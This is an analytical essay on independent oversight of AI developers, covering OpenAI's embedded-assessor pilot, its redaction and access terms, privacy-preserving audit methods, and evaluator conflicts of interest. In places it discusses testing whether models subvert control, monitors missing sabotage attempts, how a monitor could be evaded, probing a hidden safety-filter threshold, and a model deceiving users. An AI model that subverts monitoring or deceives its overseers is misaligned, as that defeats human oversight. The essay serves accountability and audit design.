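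Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than auditing. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and mainly helps OpenAI monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thought this seemed a lot like contract work, though he welcomed the extra help for OpenAI. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings may make the models safer, but the public should not count them as an independent check unless Goodfire publishes enough for outsiders to judge OpenAI's claims.

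### Apollo's terms

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. The third claim would be hard to check without OpenAI's internal records, because the public never sees most of this use.

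Apollo's summary of its publication terms, which Mowshowitz reproduces, contains four main provisions.

One public report will cover the incentives in training, and another will cover the remaining three claims. Each must describe Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. This is a clear improvement on METR's June evaluation. The promise to publish also makes it harder to drop an assessment without the public knowing, as could have happened with any company's part in METR's first joint report.

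OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". It can still request redactions of an unfavorable finding for another reason, and it may often have one. If Apollo found that a monitor misses a third of attempts to sabotage a test, for example, the result would be embarrassing but might also help someone evade the monitor. OpenAI could reasonably ask Apollo to remove the method of evasion. A request to remove the failure rate as well would be harder to justify, but Apollo's summary does not specify who decides if the two sides disagree.

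Under the clause on evidence, Apollo could publish a conclusion that training encouraged subversion but have to leave out the experiments that persuaded it. Readers would be in much the same position as with METR's report on Anthropic's research speed.

Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two days during training. Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the monitoring records. If it can't access those records, it has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

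OpenAI has no right under these terms to stop a finding that Apollo can prove from documents, data or its own tests, so some press reports are mostly wrong to call the terms a veto over findings. But if the only evidence is an employee's account, OpenAI can in effect block the finding by refusing to attest to it. How often this happens will depend on what else Apollo can access, because with fewer records it has fewer ways to confirm what staff say.

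A fair reason for the rule is that employees can be wrong about work outside their own team, and a casual remark is weak support for a public accusation. A formal statement also puts the company on record, but it can still be wrong, as Anthropic's mistaken answer to METR in 2025 showed.

Apollo can say publicly how redactions affected its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes OpenAI's agreement to them as an essential part of the pilot. The rights discourage OpenAI from withholding important information, since Apollo can tell the public when this weakens a conclusion, but they don't give Apollo any more evidence. Anthropic's October terms likewise let METR comment on redactions.

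### What Transluce can't publish

Of the four assessors, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the most detailed account of its agreement with OpenAI. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI had to approve the staff Transluce sent and could screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

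Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say whether the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

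This second restriction is closer to a veto than anything in Apollo's summary. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model. If it found that the model regularly deceived its users and that OpenAI's tests missed this, it could not publish the result, even with the sensitive details removed. Yet a main argument for embedded evaluators was that serious problems can arise long before release. The restriction may protect OpenAI's plans for unreleased products, but delaying publication until release, or not identifying the model in the report, could have provided much of the same protection.

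Transluce will give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to that committee. The committee has authority over OpenAI and oversees it independently of management, but it belongs to the foundation's board, so taking a dispute there is not the same as appealing to a regulator or a court.

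Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It hopes to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment with broader access, though the details are not final.

### Three dismissals

In the weeks between Altman's promise and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute over how staff may share information with outsiders. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts.

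OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe the information or name its recipient.

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. He said that he got no further details and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to a letter the three sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni was careful to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting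 safety ahead of its near-term interests.

These accounts don't entirely contradict each other. OpenAI could have authorised Korbak to talk to METR and still have prohibited him from sharing a particular document. Without knowing what he shared, outsiders can't tell whether he broke a clear rule, misjudged an unclear one, or did what his job required. If METR was under a duty of confidence, as it was in June, sharing the information with it would have been much less damaging than publishing it, but could still have broken company policy.

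Whoever is right, the dismissals are likely to make other employees more cautious. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Korbak had been OpenAI's technical point of contact for two outside evaluators investigating the incident. If he could lose his job over how he communicated with an evaluator, colleagues without that role have good reason to say nothing. The three researchers wrote in their letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had chilled its culture of open disagreement.

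The November terms could make this worse. OpenAI pre-approves the employees who may speak to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee worried about a project therefore can't speak to Apollo without the company's knowledge. Anthropic, by contrast, encouraged its staff to talk to METR's embedded team as they would to colleagues.

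A list of approved contacts could also protect employees by making it clear that talking to Apollo is part of their work. Employees would still need to know what they can share, so OpenAI could reassure them by publishing rules on this and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

### The case against the restrictions, and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Von Arx also objected that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These could show an assessor which problems worried staff, including ones not recorded in any safety document. Interviews serve a similar purpose because, Von Arx said, they "help you find your blind spots".

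This seems to me the best objection to the pilot.

But access to Slack would expose private conversations and secrets unrelated to safety, so a company could reasonably limit assessors to certain channels or supervise their searches.

In a post that NPR quoted, Korbak argued that embedded auditing will fail if a company hires auditors for one particular job instead of giving them the access its own staff have. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to quietly walk back. Korbak has a personal dispute with the company, but the terms support the first part of his criticism, since each organisation has a specific job. Mowshowitz also thought the pilot fell short of the promise, but he praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House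 Accord, and Mowshowitz considered this plausible. The accord calls only for an independent external auditor or evaluator, so OpenAI can satisfy it without keeping Altman's promise.

OpenAI's main defence is that embedded evaluation is new. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that there are no standards for it yet, and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors and share what it learns. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Ahmad argued that the company was giving assessors "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter most for testing key safety claims.

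Starting small is reasonable when a company first lets outsiders handle unreleased models. The lack of standards is a weaker excuse, because OpenAI had something to build on. Anthropic had announced its own terms a month earlier, and Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, though neither settles every question about embedded work. A lack of standards also doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access.

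OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for a secure on-site environment, disputes, attestation, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. These protocols may be more useful to later evaluators than a general promise of access, if OpenAI applies them consistently.

### "One part of one model's training"

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI publicly disagreed about what the agreement covered. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

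If Meinke is right, Apollo may be unable to answer most of its questions. A model goes through several stages of training and could learn to subvert control in any of them. Finding no incentive to do so in one stage would be little evidence about the others, and none about how models behave once staff start using them. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), researchers at Nightingale also warned that the limits could prevent a definitive result.

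OpenAI and Apollo may be describing different things. OpenAI divided Apollo's work into two stages and listed the access only for the first, so it might intend to provide the rest later. But Meinke was referring to the full scope, and Apollo would presumably know whether OpenAI had refused the access or only delayed it.

Apollo had already accepted less than it thought necessary. In September, it argued for employee-equivalent access, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight. In November, it agreed to "scoped rules of access", though according to EconoTimes it also said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo may have judged that a limited pilot would teach it more than staying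 outside, and might lead to better terms. The risk is that OpenAI can advertise a respected evaluator's presence even if the evaluator can't establish much.

Apollo's right to discuss the limits on its access has already been useful. Under the terms METR accepted in June, OpenAI could have removed a complaint like Meinke's from the published evaluation. Instead, the public heard about the problem within three weeks of the announcement, while OpenAI still had time to widen access.

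## Secure rooms and remote queries: letting researchers use data they cannot take away

Apollo and OpenAI disagree about how much Apollo's staff may see. National statistics offices have faced a similar problem for decades with the tax, health and census records that people supplied in confidence. They let researchers see a lot of this data but take very little away. Economists often need the individual records because published totals can't show, for example, whether the people who lost their jobs one year were the same people who fell ill the next.

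In the United States, approved researchers use such records at Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, which are secure rooms at universities and Federal Reserve banks. Seven federal agencies supply data directly through the centers, according to the Census Bureau's *Partner and Collaborating Agencies*. In Britain, the UK Statistics Authority accredits researchers under the Digital Economy Act 2017.

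### The Five Safes

In the early 2000s, staff at Britain's Office for National Statistics began grouping their checks under five headings, now called the Five Safes. The American centers make much the same checks.

| Check | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Background check and a lifelong oath of confidentiality | Research qualifications or experience, plus training and a test |
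| Safe projects | Approval by the agencies that own the data; projects using Census Bureau data must also benefit the bureau's work | An independent panel considers ethics and the public good |
| Safe settings | Terminals that run on the bureau's computers, with no way to copy files out | Accredited secure systems, which some researchers can reach remotely |
| Safe data | Names and other direct identifiers removed | The same |
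| Safe outputs | Staff check results before release | The same |

A strong check in one area can make up for a weaker one in another. For example, a researcher in a secure room can safely use records that are too detailed to send by email.

The last and least familiar check is of the results a researcher wants to take out. Suppose a table shows average hospital pay by town, and one town has only two hospitals. Each could use its own figure to work out the other's, so the checker would ask for a larger area. The checker looks for facts about a person or a business and cannot block a study because its conclusion is unwelcome. A statistics office can follow that rule more easily than an AI developer can, because most studies are not about the office itself. The office also answers to outside bodies. The UK Statistics Authority's *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026), for example, went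 to Parliament and the three devolved legislatures, as the law requires.

Researchers who disclose confidential records can be imprisoned for up to five years in the United States and two in Britain, and the American fine can reach $250,000. Because these penalties fall on the individual, researchers have a strong reason to be careful even if their university would pay for a breach of contract.

The Census Bureau counts more than 600 current or completed projects by outside researchers at the American centers. Its public list gives each project's title, abstract, researchers and data sets, so anyone can see who received access to what. Most AI developers disclose less than this about their evaluators. But the list doesn't record breaches, so it can't show how often researchers break the rules.

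### One question, from proposal to answer

A researcher in a secure room can still look at the records. OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes open-source privacy software, tries to make that unnecessary. Its program PySyft runs on the data owner's server. A researcher sends it a question written as code, the owner approves the code, and the researcher receives only the answer. xD (2024), a technology team at the US Census Bureau, explored with its Italian and Canadian counterparts how PySyft could link data held in different countries.

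The best-documented trial on AI systems came out of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments and technology companies formed after a terrorist attacked two mosques in New Zealand in 2019. In 2023, four outside researchers used PySyft to study the algorithms that recommend videos on Dailymotion and posts on LinkedIn. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how Dailymotion handled one of the researchers' questions.

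1. Dailymotion loaded a data set onto a secure server. It matched each video's title, tags and other details with how strongly the algorithm recommended it.
2. The company gave the researchers mock data, which lets them write and test code without seeing a real record.
3. The researchers proposed to study whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, and submitted their code with an explanation of the method.
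4. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and allowed the code to run on the real data.
5. The researchers received the result. The algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

Other queries showed that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations, and that LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly, according to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*. The researchers learned this about live systems without handling anyone's viewing history. Beers and Toner add that the method avoided an extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the data.

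OpenMined's case study for the British government, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, says that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. It also warns that PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help.

The owner can also refuse any question. Dailymotion approved a question whose answer did it no harm, and a reader can't tell whether it would have approved a more awkward one. Beers and Toner acknowledge this and suggest that the law should require companies to answer important questions they would prefer to decline. The Digital Services Act already gives a regulator that power over large platforms. PySyft could deliver the data after the regulator approves an application, but it would not shorten the queue of applications.

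### How harmless answers add up

Answers to queries can reveal a record that the researcher never saw. Suppose a chatbot company lets a researcher ask for averages but never for one user's data. The researcher asks for the average number of messages about suicide that the 100 users at a certain school sent last month, and the answer is 2.5. For the 99 of those users who were born before a certain date, the answer is 2.0. The totals are therefore 250 and 198 messages, so the researcher can work out that the remaining user sent 52.

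100 × 2.5 − 99 × 2.0 = 250 − 198 = 52

The pupil missing from the second group sent 52 messages about suicide. Anyone who knows which pupil is the youngest now knows who sent them. A rule against questions about small groups wouldn't have prevented this, because both groups were large. The Census Bureau faced the same problem on a much larger scale when its own staff reconstructed individual records from tables it had published from the 2010 census.

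The usual defence is differential privacy. The software adds random noise to each answer, so that any given answer would be almost as likely if one person's record were missing. A number called epsilon (ε) sets what "almost" means:

P(answer, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(answer, without the record)

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

Suppose the company counts at most 60 messages per user and sets ε at 1 for each question. The standard method then adds noise of about 85 messages to each total. The difference of 52 has an error of about 120, so it reveals very little about the pupil. But the school's average of 2.5 also has an error of about 0.85, which makes it nearly useless for research. With a million users, the same noise would change the average by less than 0.0001. Differential privacy therefore works well for questions about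 many users but badly for questions about small groups, which may be the ones a safety researcher is most worried about.

Repeating a query also averages out the noise. A researcher who asked both questions 100 times, with fresh noise each time, could cut the error on the difference from 120 to 12, and the 52 would be detectable again. Data owners therefore set a privacy budget, which limits the total ε a researcher can use. LinkedIn did this for a data set of about 70 million rows, according to OpenDP, a project that makes differential-privacy software. But if each researcher has a separate budget, two who pool their answers can learn more than either was meant to.

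Differential privacy protects the people in the data, but it may not protect a trade secret, which is often a fact about the system as a whole. Suppose a safety filter scores every message from 0 to 1 and blocks those above a secret cut-off. A researcher could ask whether the filter blocks most messages that score about 0.5, then try 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Ten questions would locate the cut-off to within about 0.001. With thousands of messages at each score, the noise that differential privacy adds to the answers would hardly matter. The company has to rely on a reviewer to notice what the questions would reveal together, and a cautious reviewer may start refusing harmless ones.

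### Sealing the model and the test together

Evaluators also have secrets, chiefly their test questions, because a developer that saw them could train its model to answer them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing methods of outside evaluation protected these secrets especially poorly.

A secure enclave, a processor that keeps everything in its memory encrypted, can protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's test. Even the company running the computer can't read them. Each chip uses secret numbers built in by its manufacturer to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the software they agreed on. If the fingerprints match, the developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the test. The enclave runs the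 test, releases the result and shuts down.

Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) tried this with OpenMined in 2024. In place of their real secrets, they used GPT-2 (an old public model) and five rows from a public set of biology questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reported that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest writing, reading and approving code, and a real test would need much more of this work. The total also excludes the time needed to set up the servers and get each organisation's permission to take part.

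In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had arranged the first such test of a company's real model. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

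The guarantee was weaker than it sounds. The plan lets each side hide part of its code if software confirms that the hidden part uses only approved functions that can't send data out. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that adapting Gemini's code to this rule was too much work, so some of it ran without inspection or automatic checks. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

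An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In this test, the cloud provider was Google, whose model AVERI was testing. The hardware would still have made it hard for Google to read the prompts, but AVERI had to trust Google more than it would have had to trust an unrelated host. Using another company's cloud would help, although Google might then worry more about its weights.

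The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can run a test this way, but the public learned nothing from it about how safe Gemini is, because Trask, Messing and colleagues don't report how it scored. As in 2024, they identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Larger models would need many enclaves working together. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

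### Proving which model answered

A developer could pass a test in an enclave with one model and serve the public another. Cryptographic proofs can detect such a switch. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, published on 2 November 2026, introduced a prototype called FlashProve. A company first commits to a particular model by making a sealed cryptographic record of its weights that it can't later change. It can then attach a proof to an answer that the committed model produced it. The proofs are "zero-knowledge", meaning that they reveal nothing about the weights except that the claim is true.

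An auditor could test the committed model and later check that customers were getting answers from that same model. Anthropic also suggests that such proofs could help verify that companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead of proofs at 70 to 95 times the normal computation. ("MoE", or mixture of experts, is a design that uses only part of the model for each word.) Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, accordingly calls the release "intermediate progress".

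Spot checks would take much less work than proving every answer. Suppose a company secretly uses a different model for 1% of its answers, and an auditor demands proofs for 300 past answers chosen at random. The chance of catching at least one substitution is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This works only if the company can't predict which answers the auditor will choose.

Repeated proofs can leak secrets, just as repeated averages can. *Sable* (2026) describes a rival system whose proofs are not zero-knowledge. If a company used it on a model with secret weights, about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak them, so for now the system suits only models whose weights are already public. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial AI services, avoids the problem by masking every value that depends on the weights with fresh random numbers in each proof. Its protection therefore doesn't run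 out with repeated use, as a privacy budget does.

But a proof about a model's calculation covers only that calculation, not how the company trained the model, whether the answer was safe, or what happened afterwards. For example, OpenAI could prove that the right model replied to a suicidal teenager even if its system never sent the alert to the parents.

### What a query can't find

A remote query seems ideal for counting those alerts, because the records are extremely private and the researcher only needs totals. The researcher could write code to count how many alerts the system triggered and how many it delivered.

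Counting the conversations that should have triggered an alert but didn't is harder, because someone has to read real conversations to identify them. A researcher who has seen only mock conversations may write code that misses the slang teenagers use, and so report too few missed alerts. For this question, it is better to follow the statistics offices and let the researcher read a sample of real conversations, with names removed, in a room that nothing leaves without a check.

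The company may also load the wrong data. PySyft can run the approved code correctly on a data set that is missing half the users, as Facebook's was. Beers and Toner hope that later versions will stop companies from deleting records or swapping models before an audit. A company could partly address the problem by depositing a fingerprint of its logs with a regulator every day, which would let an auditor detect later changes but wouldn't reveal events the company had never logged.

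Most importantly, a query answers only the question it was written to answer. METR learned of the gap in Anthropic's scan of its training tasks by asking follow-up questions, and it found the flaw in the staff survey by reading the survey. Nobody would have thought to write a query to look for either problem. An auditor who doesn't yet know what went wrong needs to browse documents and talk to people, and no program can approve those conversations in advance.

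### Clean teams

Companies planning a merger have a method that does allow browsing. Competition law limits how far rivals can share prices, customer lists and similar information before a deal closes, but they need to compare it to know what the deal is worth. So they appoint a "clean team", usually outside lawyers and consultants, sometimes with a few employees who have no part in sales or pricing. The team studies both companies' documents in a "clean room", which is now normally a restricted website. Lawyers check the team's reports before anyone else in either company reads them. If the deal collapses, employees on the team may have to stay out of competing jobs for a while.

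Technology companies also use "data clean room" for a system that gives researchers data for a fixed period and then deletes the data and the researchers' code. OpenMined objects that this leaves researchers with considerable legal liability and makes their studies hard to repeat.

A clean team of auditors could read internal memos and incident reports from several AI developers and publish only combined findings. This could help answer questions that no single company's data can, such as whether the same safeguard keeps failing at every company. METR's joint report on four companies came close to this arrangement.

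Audits differ from mergers in the companies' motives. A buyer wants its clean team to find every problem before it pays for the other company, so it has good reason to push for full access. A developer under audit has less to gain from a thorough search, so someone else would have to insist on it, and the team's reports would have to reach readers outside the companies.

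## Deciding who can be trusted with confidential information

A clean team protects companies' secrets only if its members are suitable. In the cases so far, judges, regulators, statistics offices and developers have each chosen members, and have checked different things about them.

Vetting guards against two dangers. An outsider might leak or misuse confidential information, or might go easy on the company that supplied it. Developers mainly worry about leaks, while the public has more to lose from leniency. A check that reduces one danger can increase the other. For example, a former colleague of a developer's staff may be very unlikely to betray them, but also reluctant to criticise them.

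### The tests in use

A dash in this table marks a test that is not among a scheme's main published conditions.

| Scheme | Affiliation | Independence | Funding | Expertise | Security | Purpose | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court order (New Jersey) | – | No interest in competing software | – | An expert's support helps justify the request | Contempt of court for a breach | That case only | Judge, after the parties negotiate |
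| Digital Services Act | Research organisation | No commercial interests | Disclosed | – | Evidence that the team can protect the data | Systemic risks in the EU | National regulator |
| AI Act: the Commission's experts | – | Shared owners, managers or staff considered | Contracts with developers in at least the past 12 months considered | Appointed as experts | Duty of confidentiality | Enforcing the Act | Commission; the developer can object |
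| AI Act: evaluators under the Code of Practice | – | Independent of the developer | – | The risk concerned, and testing models | Suitable information security | Systemic risks of a model | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act: annual audit (bill) | – | No financial interest in either direction | – | Competent firm | Developer may restrict copying and location | Whether the developer follows its framework | Developer |
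| Anthropic's evaluators | – | No shares in Anthropic | No financial dependence | Testing advanced models | Contract and company hardware | Risk assessment | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's pilot (Transluce) | – | Staff screened for conflicts | No payment | – | Staff screened | One defined assessment | OpenAI |
| Statistics offices | – | – | – | Research qualifications or experience (UK) | Background check (US) or training (UK), and a secure system | An approved project | Agencies that own the data (US); statistics authority and a panel (UK) |

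Only the Digital Services Act insists on a research organisation. In half of the schemes, the developer chooses who examines it.

### What a university post proves

Requiring researchers to be affiliated with an institution makes it harder for a rival or a fraudster to pose as a researcher. It also means that each researcher has an employer who can discipline them. But affiliation is weak evidence of how a person will use the data.

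In 2014, the private company of Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, collected Facebook data through a personality quiz app that about 300,000 people used. Facebook at the time also let apps collect data about users' friends, and it later estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people. Kogan passed data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, against Facebook's rules. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the app had promised users not to collect their names or other identifying details and had then done so. Kogan settled the case.

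Kogan got this data as an app developer, so the case doesn't show that a scheme for vetting academics would have admitted him. But he would easily have passed a test of affiliation, and he had co-written a research paper with Facebook employees. His university's oversight didn't help much, because he collected the data through his company.

Other safeguards would have been more likely to stop him. If asked to declare his commercial interests, he would have had to disclose his company's contract or lie about it. A regulator that approved one project at a time could have refused one that supplied a political consultancy. A secure room would have worked even if he had lied, because he could not have carried the records out. When Facebook learned of the transfer in 2015, it relied on written assurances that the recipients had deleted the data.

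The affiliation rule also keeps out people who would use the data well. Journalists are the clearest example, since a news organisation got the code of New York's DNA program released. But confidential access may suit journalists badly, because a reporter who reads a memo under a duty of confidence may be unable to use the same memo when a source leaks it a month later. Many journalists would probably do better with wider public access.

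Researchers outside rich countries face several obstacles. Their universities may have no security staff to write the required letters, and they may have to travel to a developer's office in San Francisco. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing certain information. Leaving these researchers out makes audits worse as well as less fair. A team in California may not recognise how a teenager in Nairobi would hint at suicide, and so may undercount the alerts that a chatbot should have sent.

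### Skill, security and purpose

Testing for expertise lowers the risk that an evaluator finds nothing because they don't know where to look. This can do harm, because other people may take a poor inspection as proof that nothing is wrong. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. Few small organisations have all of these, and a psychiatrist who understands suicidal teenagers may have none. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let specialists work as subcontractors under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit, so the psychiatrist could take part without knowing how to inspect a model.

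Security requirements are meant to keep out hackers, but they also favour large organisations. METR had outside security advisers and a certification, and still left a database open. A group of five academics would struggle to match even those precautions. If the evaluator works on locked devices that the developer supplies, or on the developer's premises, its own systems matter less, so small groups can pass the security test more easily, at least if they live near enough to visit.

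Restricting access to a stated purpose can stop a rival from using an audit to look for ideas, but only if someone checks the researcher's code or results. Almost anyone can write "research" on a form, and Kogan could have done so truthfully about some of his work. The restriction also means that an evaluator limited to one question must ignore signs of a different problem.

### A standard written by evaluators

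Money and personal ties are harder to test for. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei and Altman promised to embed evaluators, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, signed it. The letter calls for evaluators to get the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, except to the sensitive data of customers and other outsiders.

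In return, evaluators would have to be independent of AI companies, which should not own or govern them, have other significant commercial business with them, or pay them according to their findings. Each company should also give several organisations with different expertise access and let them say publicly where they disagree. Evaluators would need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.

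The condition on other business would probably disqualify many consultancies. Anthropic pays Accenture for evaluation, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's models to business customers. Even if Accenture's evaluators are honest and highly skilled, reporting that the models were unsafe would make their colleagues' product harder to sell. Anthropic's ban on holding its shares would not address this conflict of interest.

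The letter cites AEF-1, the standard for outside evaluations that the forum published in December 2025, as an example of how to turn such conditions into fixed terms. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that METR staff contributed to the standard. Transluce and METR apply AEF-1 to their own evaluations, so organizations that use the standard helped write it. Doctors and accountants have helped write the standards for their own professions in the same way. Evaluators know better than most people what can go wrong in their work, but they also have an interest in rules they can pass.

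Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. One item on its checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, could truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* considers competing interests from the previous 48 months, and the European Commission considers those from at least the previous 12.

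Bak-Coleman gives three examples. METR answered no to this question for its November assessment of Anthropic, although one team member had discussed a job with the company. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI, which lists them as a contributor to its report on the model GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce study evaluating that model. Another person left OpenAI for METR and worked on its joint report on four companies, including OpenAI, but the report's checklist does not mention the earlier job.

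The standard also has a general rule that evaluators must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A conscientious evaluator would therefore report a job offer without being asked, and METR did disclose the one at Anthropic. The joint report is better evidence for Bak-Coleman, because it has no entry for a recent job despite the general rule. Adding a question about the past four years would take almost no effort.

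Rival developers pose a different problem. AEF-1 forbids the company under evaluation to control the evaluator but does not expressly forbid a competitor to do so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the work. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but OpenAI might reasonably ask whether its competitor's investment puts its secrets at risk. American heart associations have a useful rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panellist with ties to a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on recommendations that the product affects.

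### How strict the rules can be

Brundage and colleagues would go further than disclosure. They recommend public registers of conflicts and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Lead auditors should hold no shares directly in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team should disclose any they have. The authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, whose employers would have to live with such rules. (Not every author endorses every recommendation.)

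The paper allows exceptions because many people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that build them, and hold shares as a result. Shares in a private company are hard to sell at short notice. If a cooling-off period would exclude too many people, a recent employee could do a narrow technical job under a lead auditor who has no such ties. The lead auditor might be one in name only, with a subcontractor doing all the real work. The paper suggests requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, a rule that has improved financial audits.

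The rules on income may be harder to apply. An audit firm should not depend on a single client, and in other industries the usual limit is 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees from any one client. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. A specialist whose only clients were five of these companies, all paying equal fees, would get 20% of its income from each and exceed both limits. A global consultancy could earn the same fees from the same companies and stay well below both. A strict limit would therefore exclude the specialists and admit the firms most likely to have other business with developers. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher threshold.

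An evaluator with no shares in the developer, and no fees or job offers from it, may still want to be invited back. Disclosing conflicts of interest can't remove that pressure, which METR has acknowledged feeling.

### The case against METR

METR takes no money from developers, so it passes most of these tests, but it has also attracted the harshest criticism. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered with an unqualified no, four days after Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors and named METR as an example.

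Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with close personal ties to a client would have to step aside, and Gyges argues that the same rules would require METR to do so.

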